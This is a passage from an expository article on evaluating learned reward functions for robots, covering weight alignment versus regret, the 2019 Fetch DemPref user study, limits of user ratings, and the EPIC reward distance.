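An invented scene with two paths shows why. One path has a length of 22 and a jerk of 10, and the other has a length of 10 and a jerk of 20. With the user's equal weights, their weighted totals are 16 and 15. Lower is better, so the user prefers the second. With A's weights, the totals are 14.8 and 16, so the planner takes the first, and the regret is 1. If every length and jerk were a hundred times larger, the regret would be 100, but the alignment would still be 0.98. The same can happen with any estimate whose direction differs even slightly from that of the true weights. Some trade of one feature for another will be better under the true weights but worse under the estimate, and the theorem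 doesn't limit how large that trade can be in a given scene.

Real scenes do have limits, since a path across a kitchen can only be so long. The planner picks ξ′ because it scores at least as well as ξ* under the learned weights, and it follows from this that

regret ≤ ‖w* − w′‖ × ‖Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ′)‖

The first factor is the error in the weights, and the second is the difference between the features of the two trajectories. For estimate A, the first factor is 0.14. If the features of any two trajectories in a room differ by at most 10, the regret cannot exceed 1.4. Better weights therefore reduce the maximum possible regret in a given scene, but that maximum also depends on the scene, which alignment does not account for.

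Under the second theorem, relative reward in a test scene has no lower limit above 0, however high it is in the training scene.

Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.1 on speed and 0.9 on clearance from people, but the robot has learned weights of 1 and 0. In the training scene, one path is best for both speed and clearance, so the robot takes it and earns a relative reward of 1. The test scene has a fast path, which scores 1 for speed and 0 for clearance, and a slow path, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for clearance. The robot takes the fast path, which is worth 0.1 to the user, while the slow path is worth 0.9. Relative reward falls to 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the slow path offered ten times as much clearance, it would fall to 0.011. The error didn't show up in the training scene because the robot never had to give up speed for clearance there.

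People may value a situation because it helps them reach a goal, and a learner may mistake that situation for a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, with a constructed example, that even a slight confusion of the two can lead to a policy that performs very badly under the true reward.

### How often the scores disagree

Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran experiments on three planning problems. The first used a Dubins robot with a third feature, closeness to people. The second used a simulated car with four features, such as speed and distance from another vehicle. The third used a robot arm serving a drink, with eight features.

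For each problem, they drew 100 random sets of weights between 0 and 1. They picked some of these as the true weights of imaginary users and treated all 100 as estimates that a learning algorithm might have produced. For each user and scene, they calculated how strongly alignment correlated with relative reward across the estimates. They also calculated how strongly relative reward in a training scene correlated with relative reward in test scenes. Forty repetitions gave 1,000 combinations of user and scene, and the table shows the average correlations. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order.

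| Problem | Alignment and relative reward, Pearson | Alignment and relative reward, Spearman | Training and test reward, Pearson | Training and test reward, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins robot | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Drink serving | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.45, alignment accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in relative reward. The averages also cover a wide range of results, with Pearson's correlation between alignment and relative reward running from −0.39 to 0.96 in the driving problem. For some users and scenes, relative reward rose almost linearly with alignment. Other scenes were so easy that most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 yielded nearly all the available reward. In some harder scenes, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 yielded less than a quarter of the reward on a normalized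 scale.

Judging an alignment also requires knowing what a random guess would score. Weights between 0 and 1 are never negative, so two random sets of them point in roughly similar directions, with an average alignment of about 0.75 to 0.8. An alignment of 0.8 in these experiments is therefore hardly better than a guess. If weights can also be negative, random guesses average about 0, and an alignment of 0.8 means that the algorithm has learned a lot.

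Random estimates may not resemble those that real algorithms produce, but *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* by Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) shows a similar gap for algorithms that learned from 20 answers by simulated users in a driving task. One algorithm picked questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights and ended with an average alignment close to 0.9. Another looked for pairs of paths where a wrong guess would lose the most reward, and ended at about 0.75. Both reached an average relative reward of 1.0 to two significant figures. The second algorithm had learned less about the weights, but enough to find a good path.

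Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the correlations between training and test reward as weak for both the Dubins robot and the car. For the car, only the Pearson correlation is weak. The Spearman correlation is 0.76, so the estimates kept much of their order from one scene to another, even though the amount of reward they collected was hard to predict. A single driving scene could therefore be of some use to a researcher who only wants to know which of two learned rewards is better.

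The drink-serving task stands out with a correlation of 0.80 between training and test reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora report this difference without explaining it, but the task's design may be one reason. Its trajectories come from the 2021 study, which used a fixed set of 120 for a Fetch robot. Three of the eight features record which drink the robot picks, and three more record whether it turns the pan, moves the drink behind or over the pan, and hits the pan. Speed and height take only four values each. If different scenes offer similar options, weights that lead to the right drink in one scene will usually do so in another. For a mobile robot, by contrast, a new goal changes the length and jerk of every path. Even in the drink-serving task, the correlation fell to −0.21 in the worst case.

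### Standards that work with real people

*Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that a robot's features will usually differ from the ones a person has in mind. A real user may therefore have no true weights to find, but researchers can still check whether the learned reward predicts the user's choices.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues collected predictions and ratings in two experiments on the drink-serving task. For each learning method, participants answered ten questions comparing two trajectories. They either moved a slider to show how much they preferred one, or chose between the first, the second and "about equal". They then watched the trajectory that scored best under the learned reward and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it matched their preferences. Ten more slider answers served as the held-out test. In the table, "selected" means the algorithm chose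 the questions expected to be most informative.

| Participants | Feedback | Questions | Log-likelihood | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Slider | Selected | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 18 | Slider | Random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 | Choice | Random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 | Slider | Selected | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 | Choice | Selected | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider led to much better predictions than choices did in both experiments, but the ratings did not differ significantly in the statistical sense, and with random questions they were slightly higher for choices. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions were enough to find a trajectory close to each user's favourite. A rating concerns only that trajectory, whereas the held-out questions used random pairs, most of which were probably far from the user's favourite. A learned reward can therefore rank the best trajectory first but put the others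 in the wrong order. With only 18 and 14 participants, the experiments could also have missed a modest difference in ratings.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had people teach a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports that, after 15 questions per method, their method predicted held-out choices significantly more accurately than either a method that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features or one that asked random questions. Users separately rated the robot's final performance, which depends mainly on the shot it ends up playing, whereas prediction accuracy is averaged over many pairs of shots.

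Researchers can also ask a person to rank several trajectories and compare that ranking with the one the reward produces. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this kind in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

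The coefficient measures how closely a reward's rankings match a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one example, a car's reward is 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A driver who is safe 90 percent of the time and crashes 10 percent of the time earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while a person would probably rank the parked car higher. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient gives all pairs equal weight, although this error could encourage a policy that crashes on one trip in ten.

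The example also shows why the person has to judge risky behaviour as well as single runs. Suppose the person's true reward for a crash is −500 rather than −50. Both rewards rank a safe drive first, a parked car second and a crash last, so they would agree on every comparison of single runs. But under the true reward, the risky driver averages −41 and ranks below the parked car. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves more generally that if people always choose the clip with the higher total reward, even unlimited comparisons may not identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

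A few well-chosen trajectories can be enough for a ranking. In a small simulation where an agent looks for food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200. They recommend using trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, because errors elsewhere can go unnoticed when all the trajectories come from one narrow region. In their study of 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, participants chose between pairs of reward functions and picked the one that trained the better policy 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. However, the coefficient was calculated from a ranking based on the task's own score, and a person's ranking would be less consistent.

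When the true reward is known, the same coefficient can compare it with a learned one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for five learning methods. When a simulated humanoid has to stand, the coefficients range from −0.01 to 0.63. The comparison uses trajectories the robot encountered during training, so a high value would not show that the learned reward matches the true one in other situations.

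Held-out choices also have this limitation if they come from the same scenes as the training data. In *Causal Confusion And Reward Misidentification In Preference-based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied learned rewards that predicted held-out preferences with very little error but still failed in situations unlike those in the data.

### Testing in more than one scene

Wilde and Alonso-Mora used relatively simple planning problems, so their results do not show how serious the disagreements are in more complex or real settings. Their theorems cover the worst case and do not show which kinds of features make large losses likely. They also did not examine how often these measures have misled researchers in published studies.

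Their main suggestion is to measure relative reward or regret in several test scenes. Researchers could also search for the scenes where a learned reward does worst. This might give a limit on the loss in any scene, which random scenes cannot do. In the Dubins example, the largest regret is 0.17 for A and 0.52 for B, so a researcher who wants to avoid large losses would choose A, even though B is perfect in one scene.

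They also suggest changing the weights after learning. Since many sets of weights may do equally well in the training scene, a program could pick the set with the best worst-case result in other scenes. They also consider redesigning the features so that reward changes more smoothly with the weights, but are unsure whether there is a general way to do this. They leave all these ideas to future work.

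Testing in several scenes can show that a learned reward works with a planner, but a new policy trained on that reward may still behave badly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) warns that this can happen even when the policy trained alongside the reward behaves well. Retraining tests check for this problem.

Ellis and colleagues apply the same concern to the learning stage. Their algorithm chooses questions that help it find a reward that behaves like the true one, rather than trying to determine every weight exactly. Researchers select the measure of similarity, such as how the reward ranks trajectories in the setting where the robot will work. In one simulated test, a robot had to learn where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The questions showed a Sawyer robot arm, but the reward was for a Jaco arm. By all three measures they used, the learned reward matched the true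 one on the Jaco arm better than a reward learned from questions chosen only to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. All the answers came from simulated users. The method also requires sample trajectories from the setting where the robot will work. If people answer questions about a simulator but the robot will work in the real world, Ellis and colleagues recommend using trajectories from the real robot to judge the reward.

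## Whether a high rating shows a good reward: the 2019 Fetch robot study

The user study by Palan and colleagues is useful for examining how much a rating can show about a learned reward. Fifteen people each trained the arm of a physical Fetch robot in two ways and then judged both results. They clearly preferred one system, and the other often failed in a way the experimenters traced to its reward.

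### Training the arm twice

The study used the reaching task from the earlier examples, with a goal to reach, a box to avoid and an instruction to keep the gripper low. The experimenters did not say how to weigh these aims against each other. Six participants had worked with robots before, but none knew either system.

With one system, the participant gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and an algorithm estimated the reward weights from them by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). With the other, called DemPref, the participant gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison questions. The experimenters varied which system came first so that practice at the keyboard would not favour either one.

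DemPref uses the demonstration to get a rough estimate of the weights and the comparisons to refine it. Both steps use the earlier formulas for demonstrations and choices. For demonstrations, Palan and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes a trajectory with a reward one point higher only about 11 percent more likely to be demonstrated, so one clumsy demonstration doesn't rule out many weights. For comparisons, they set β to 5, which means a person should pick the better of two trajectories that differ by one point about 99 percent of the time.

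DemPref then looks for the most useful pair of trajectories to show. It picks A and B to maximize

min( E[1 − P(A chosen | w)], E[1 − P(B chosen | w)] )

where E is the average over the current distribution of weights. The first term is the share of the distribution that disappears if the person picks A, and the second is the share that disappears if they pick B. If 90 percent of the plausible weights clearly favour A, picking A removes only 10 percent, and the pair scores 0.1. A pair that splits the plausible weights evenly scores 0.5. Finding each pair took about 45 seconds.

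Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of feedback so that a simulated user would reach similar weight accuracy with both systems. This makes the comparison fairer, but the participants' accuracy may still have differed between the systems. A simulated user's demonstrations come from a planner that optimizes for the true reward, whereas several participants complained that the arm was hard to control. Adding poor demonstrations can also do harm, because they make the algorithm assign more probability to the wrong weights. In a simulated version of the task, DemPref learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one.

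### Ratings and an unexpected failure

Participants watched three rollouts per system on the physical arm. The experimenters had trained the policies in simulation with PPO. For the test, they used two altered versions of the teaching scene, balanced across the study, to check that the robot had not merely adapted to the original.

After each set of rollouts, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot accomplished the task well, that it did what they wanted, that it was easy to train, and that they would want to use the system again. At the end, they said which robot had accomplished the task better and which system they would prefer for training a robot on a similar task.

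Participants favoured DemPref on both comparison questions (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.0201 for each). They did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Some disliked the wait before each question, and one found it hard to work out what the two options were meant to show.

The paper does not report how many people chose each system. If all 15 made a choice, the usual approximation for this test gives p = 0.0201 only for a split of 12 to 3. An exact sign test, which is better suited to so few either-or choices, would give p = 0.035. If 12 of the 15 chose DemPref, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people who would choose it runs from about 55 to 93 percent, so the preference is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

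Palan and colleagues were surprised by how badly the IRL robot did. The arm often did not move towards the goal at all. They found that several of the learned rewards put too much weight on staying away from the box. In one of the test scenes, the box was closer to the robot than it had been during teaching. Reaching for the goal there brought the arm near the box, and under the learned reward the penalty for this was larger than the gain from reaching the goal.

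They describe this as overfitting to the training scene, and expect better features and more varied training scenes to reduce it. DemPref overfit much less, which they take as a hint that learning from comparisons is more robust. They do not report how many of the 15 IRL rewards overfit.

### Whether the rating reflects what the user wants

It is tempting to conclude that the DemPref reward is good because users rated the DemPref robot as successful. This conclusion depends on four assumptions:

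- The rating reflects what the user wants.
- The rollouts the user watched are typical of the policy.
- The policy behaves well because it optimises the learned reward.
- A bad reward would have produced visibly worse behaviour in the test scene.

Ratings can miss important flaws that the user cannot see, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a more dangerous example. It tests methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. In one simulated task, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. One policy earned a high benchmark score even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of a 300 kg load.

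Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained policies for task completion. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on simpler manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. Two raters are very few, and the benchmark scores are also flawed. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as high as the best trained ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark rather than the raters.

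This worry has a good answer in the Fetch study. Someone standing next to the robot can see how close the gripper gets to the goal, how high it is and whether it hits the box. Users also know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and may express them better by judging than by demonstrating. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the source of the earlier driving example, found that people want a car that drives less aggressively than they do, and that they prefer the style they believe to be their own. A reward learned from their driving would make the car too aggressive for them, and their ratings would reveal this.

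The ratings in this study may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the experimenters set the table much lower for the rollouts on the real robot, for safety. They told the participants, who had to allow for the difference when judging how well the arm had reached the goal. Second, participants knew which system had produced which robot, since they had to rate the training as well as the result. Someone annoyed by the keyboard might have given the IRL robot a lower rating because of it. The RoboArena evaluators, by contrast, did not know which policy they were watching.

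*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the broader problem that errors in training and testing a reward tend to coincide when both rely on human approval. If a participant misjudges the gripper's height from where they stand, their comparisons will teach DemPref that mistake. They will then repeat the mistake when they rate the robot, and their rating will be too high.

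### What three rollouts can show

If a policy hits the box in one run out of five, a participant who watches three independent rollouts has a 51 percent chance of seeing no collision. If the policy hits the box in half its runs, that chance is still 12.5 percent.

Together, the 15 participants saw 45 rollouts per system. If every DemPref policy hit the box one time in five, the chance of 45 rollouts without a hit would be less than 1 in 20,000. The study therefore gives some evidence of how DemPref performs on average in the two test scenes. It gives much less evidence about any single reward, because each participant taught a different one and watched only three rollouts from the policy trained on it.

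More rollouts would better estimate how often a policy fails, but they would still show only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks at or near the top. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives this as a reason to compare how two rewards rank a broad set of trajectories, instead of relying on a trained policy's performance. For example, a learned reward might wrongly rank hitting the box above stopping short of the goal. As long as the arm can reach the goal without touching the box, this error does not affect the rollouts.

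### Good behaviour without a good reward

A policy can also behave well for reasons unrelated to its reward. The clearest evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on recorded runs. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Policies trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had made the recordings, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward. The same thing happened with several algorithms on dozens of sets of recordings.

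Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. A recording stops early if the agent touches the lava. The longest recordings end at the key, where the agent can stay. To avoid unknown risks, offline algorithms assign low values to situations that the recordings do not cover. The policy therefore learns to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible, which takes it to the key whatever the reward.

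This mechanism doesn't apply to the Fetch study, because PPO learns from new attempts in simulation. Li and colleagues note that such online methods are much more sensitive to errors in the reward. The IRL arm's failure to reach the goal is also evidence that the reward mattered, since the arm would have succeeded if the training procedure or the robot's controls produced good reaching whatever the reward.

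The doubt is more serious for the many newer systems that start from a policy that has already learned the task from demonstrations, because the robot may perform well enough to earn its rating before any training on the learned reward begins. For offline methods, Li and colleagues suggest repeating the training with a deliberately wrong reward as a control, which would help here too. If users rate the resulting robot just as highly, their ratings are no evidence that the learned reward is good.

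### Scenes in which a wrong reward looks right

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a bad reward that produces perfect behaviour. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the robot can reach A, it does what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

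A wrong reward can also pass more than one test. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to predict the reward in a grid world where an agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block. The block disappears from view when the agent covers it, and the network learned to predict a reward whenever no goal block was visible. When the researchers removed the block from the image, the network still predicted a reward close to 1.

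Policies trained on this learned reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. This was also the case in a second scene with two goal blocks, although the network's outputs there were quite different from the true rewards. Michaud and colleagues describe a third scene, which they did not run, with an object that deletes all the goal blocks. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and receive no true reward.

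The invented example of the straight path and the detour shows why one scene reveals so little. Their features, which are distance to the goal, height and distance to the box, are (3, 2, 1) and (4, 2, 3). If an arm that optimises its reward takes the detour, its weights must satisfy

w · [(4, 2, 3) − (3, 2, 1)] = w₁ + 2w₃ ≥ 0

The careful user's weights, (−0.5, −0.2, 0.8), satisfy this condition, but the hurried user's weights, (−0.9, −0.2, 0.3), do not. A careful user who sees the detour can therefore rule out the hurried user's reward. But the weights (−0.1, −0.2, 0.9), which give very little value to reaching the goal, also satisfy the condition. Because both paths have the same height, so do the weights (−0.5, 0.2, 0.8), which reward the arm for rising higher.

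A test can detect too much weight on the box only if a good arm has to move closer to the box to reach the goal. The nearer box in the Fetch study created this situation. The best defense of the study is that this change of scene exposed a serious error in some of the IRL rewards. The DemPref rewards largely avoided that error. The same scene would not necessarily expose a wrong weight on height, because exposing that error would require the low path to have some other disadvantage.

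Researchers can look for revealing scenes systematically. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot as aligned with a user if every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the user's. It shows that a tester may need to observe the robot in only two specially constructed environments to verify this for an infinite family of environments. The result is theoretical and assumes that the robot acts optimally for its reward and that the tester can build whatever environment the test requires.

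*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical approach. Its algorithm draws several sets of weights that fit a person's answers so far and finds the best trajectory for each set. It then varies the scene, for example by moving objects on a table, to find one where the person's choice between two of these trajectories would be most informative about the weights. *CRED* uses these scenes to ask better questions during learning, but an experimenter could use the same search to choose test scenes.

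### When a good reward gets a low rating

It is also unsafe to infer from a low rating that the reward is bad. Gleave and colleagues point out that a training algorithm may fail to optimise even a reward that perfectly matches the user's preferences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists some of the choices that could affect the result, such as the algorithm, the design of the policy network and the amount of computation, and notes that researchers do not know which matter most. Differences between the simulator and the real robot, or a poor view of a successful run, can also lower a rating.

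A reward can even be accurate and hard to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this problem in language models. They measured how much the reward varies among the outputs that a policy is likely to produce. If this variance is small, the training algorithm gets little indication of which outputs to make more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

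variance^(−1/3)

so that a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time by a factor of 10. A reward that ranks every output correctly can therefore train more slowly than a much less accurate one. In some of their experiments, a learned reward even produced better results than the true reward did.

A reward that gives a robot arm 1 for stopping within a millimetre of the goal and 0 otherwise may describe exactly what the user wants. But if all the early attempts miss by several centimetres, they all earn 0, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The user would see the arm moving aimlessly and would give it a low rating.

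Palan and colleagues could rule out this explanation in several cases because the reward had only three weights. They could see that the weight on the box was too large and that the learned reward was higher for staying away from the goal than for reaching it, so the optimiser had found the behaviour the reward favoured.

A similar check works for any reward that can score a trajectory. The experimenter uses the learned reward to score the failed rollout and a better trajectory from the same scene, such as a successful demonstration. If the better trajectory scores higher, the optimiser missed it, and the reward may be fine. If the failed rollout scores higher, the reward ranks at least these two trajectories in the wrong order. Running the policy in simulation also helps. If the arm succeeds there but fails on the real robot, the difference between the simulator and the robot is a likely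 cause.

### Comparing two rewards under the same optimiser

Many of these problems matter less when comparing two rewards. Suppose stopping PPO training too early lowers the robot's rating by two points on the seven-point scale under each reward, and a generous participant adds one point to every rating. Each rating is then one point too low, but the difference between the two is still correct. If the optimiser, amount of training, robot, scenes and users are the same for both rewards, none of them can easily explain why the robot did better with one reward than the other.

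In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer stood partly open. They trained some policies on the reward model Robometer and others on a simulator signal that measured whether the task was complete, using the same starting policy, optimiser and amount of training. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per row of the table.

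| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies succeeded more often than before, but they also opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often, which the success rate alone would not show. Their success rate was only 2.5 percentage points below the result for the simulator's signal, well within the margin of error. The simulator's signal led to no such increase in wrong-drawer openings, so the optimiser and the robot cannot have caused it. The rate of wrong-drawer openings was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's signal, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 25 points.

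The Fetch study's main strength is that it is also a comparison. Each participant taught both systems, and the experimenters used PPO for both rewards. The result supports the claim that DemPref led to better-rated behaviour than IRL under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the DemPref rewards were good. With the IRL rewards, the robot often made no move towards the goal, so even a DemPref reward with badly wrong weights could have led to higher ratings.

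A claim about absolute quality needs a fixed reference. Luo and colleagues used the policies trained on the simulator's signal. In a user study, experimenters can create a reference by giving participants a reward to teach, as Merker and colleagues did. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a study that measured weight alignment and regret with 101 online participants. The study averaged regret over all the weights that the robot still considered possible, so the measure also included the robot's remaining uncertainty.

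Comparing two rewards under the same optimiser does not remove the optimiser's influence if it works better with one of them. Razin and colleagues prove that the reward that trains fastest can depend on the starting policy, so repeating the experiment from a different one may reverse the order of the two rewards. A comparison also doesn't remove a bias that affects only one condition, such as annoyance with the keyboard after five demonstrations. Because DemPref and IRL received different kinds and amounts of feedback, the study cannot show which part of DemPref made the difference.

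### When only the behaviour matters

If the robot will do one task in one setting with a fixed policy, a user might reasonably care only that the arm reaches the goal, and not about the reward's weights. The reward was then only a tool for making the policy, so it does not matter whether it would have been wrong somewhere else. The experimenter can test the policy directly with enough rollouts in that setting, provided they also measure what users cannot see.

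The objection no longer holds if someone wants to reuse the reward. An engineer may train a new policy because the furniture has moved, apply the reward to a different arm, or continue training with a stronger optimiser. Any of these changes can make new trajectories available or help the optimiser find ones it had missed. Errors in the reward that had no effect on the first policy can then determine what the next one does. In the Fetch study, a small change of this kind, moving the box closer, was enough to keep some of the IRL arms from reaching for the goal.

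Reuse is also the usual reason for learning a reward. Someone who needs only one movement can often record a good demonstration and play it back. Michaud and colleagues add that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it, because a goal can stay simple while the means of achieving it become more complicated. If so, checking the reward will become more useful as robots become more capable.

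### What the journal version adds

The journal version of the study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describes the same 15-participant experiment and reports no further tests of the rewards the participants taught. Most of the new work is about how the robot should choose its questions.

The original rule for choosing questions has an awkward flaw. If both trajectories in a pair are identical, each has a 50 percent chance of being picked, and the pair gets the highest possible score of 0.5. Yet the answer reveals nothing about the weights. The journal version replaces the rule with information gain:

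information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is how uncertain the person would be given their own weights. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. If half of the plausible weights clearly favour A and the other half B, the gain is close to 1 bit. The paper also proves that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Under its stopping rule, the robot asks no more questions once the information from the best one no longer justifies the burden of asking it.

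The researchers tested the new questions on 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and on 12 people with the physical Fetch robot. Participants found the new questions easier to answer in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from the new questions (p < 0.05).

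The paper treats this preference as evidence that the new questions lead to reward weights that fit the user better. As in the original study, the evidence is comparative and based on a small sample of behaviour, here one trajectory per reward. Participants ranked the features by importance at the start to help them answer consistently, but the paper does not report whether the learned weights matched these rankings. The researchers left out the final comparison on the physical Fetch robot because optimising the arm's trajectories would have taken too much computation. The new Fetch experiment therefore shows that the questions were easier, but not whether the learned rewards were better.

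## Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Testing a learned reward function by training a policy on it takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the learned reward function directly with another one. They collect a set of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and calculate both rewards for every transition. Subtracting one set of values from the other can be misleading, though, because two reward functions can give very different values and still lead to the same behaviour.

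### Scaling and shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes no preference, as with the doubled weights in the first example. Some added bonuses don't change the best behaviour either. Policies often learn faster if they get a reward for progress as well as for reaching the goal. In potential-based shaping, an engineer gives each state a number h(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

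shaped reward = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding a potential-based shaping term to a reward function leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that any other added term can change the best policies in some environment.

Suppose an arm can be far from its goal, near it or at it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true reward is 3 for every step that ends at the goal. An engineer creates a second reward by shaping the true one with potentials of 0 for far, 10 for near and 20 for at the goal. A third, lenient reward is 3 for every step that ends near the goal or at it.

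| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Lenient reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| far → far | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| far → near | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| far → goal | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| near → far | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| near → near | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| near → goal | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| goal → far | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| goal → near | 0 | −11 | 3 |
| goal → goal | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The shaped reward is harmless, even though it matches the true reward in only one row and the lenient reward matches it in six. An arm that starts far away, passes through the near state to the goal and stays there has a return of 27 under both the true and the shaped reward. If it stops in the near state forever, its return is 0 under both. The potentials cancel because each step adds γh(s′) and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only the potential of the first state remains, and no policy can change it. Under the lenient reward, stopping near the goal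 and reaching it both give a return of 30, so this reward does not favor finishing the task.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores scaling and shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are drawn independently from a chosen distribution of states, and A is drawn from a chosen distribution of actions. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, then subtracts the average reward for leaving s and γ times the average reward over all moves. A state's high potential lowers every reward for leaving that state, so these averages contain the potentials and cancel them.

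In the example, with all states equally likely, the shaped reward averages 10 for leaving far, 0 for leaving near and −10 for leaving goal, so the overall average is 0. The canonical reward for moving from far to goal is therefore 21 + 0.9 × (−10) − 10 − 0 = 2, and for moving from near to goal it is 11 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 − 0 = 2. Every move that ends at the goal gets 2, and every other move gets −1. The true reward has the same canonical form. The lenient reward's canonical form is 1 for moves that end near or at the goal and −2 for the rest.

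The second step removes scale by measuring how strongly the two canonical rewards correlate:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over the chosen transitions. The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Over the nine transitions, the shaped reward is at a distance of 0 from the true one, and doubling it would not change that. The lenient reward's correlation with the true one is 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.5. Without the first step, the shaped reward would be at a distance of 0.41 and would look almost as wrong as the lenient one.

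The first step changes little if both rewards depend only on where a move ends, as the true and lenient rewards do. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the EPIC distance then depends only on the ordinary correlation between the two rewards. The paper uses this result to compare a true goal reward with scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text.

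### Which transitions to compare

The result depends on which transitions the researcher includes, a choice Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. The two rewards differ only on moves that end near the goal but not at it, so the lenient reward has a distance of 0 if a sample contains only moves that end far away or at the goal.

They tested this dependence in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards from direct labels of the true reward, from comparisons, and from demonstrations, using two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. They also built a trick reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The spot is far from the start, on the other side of the wall and away from the best path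 to the goal. They trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

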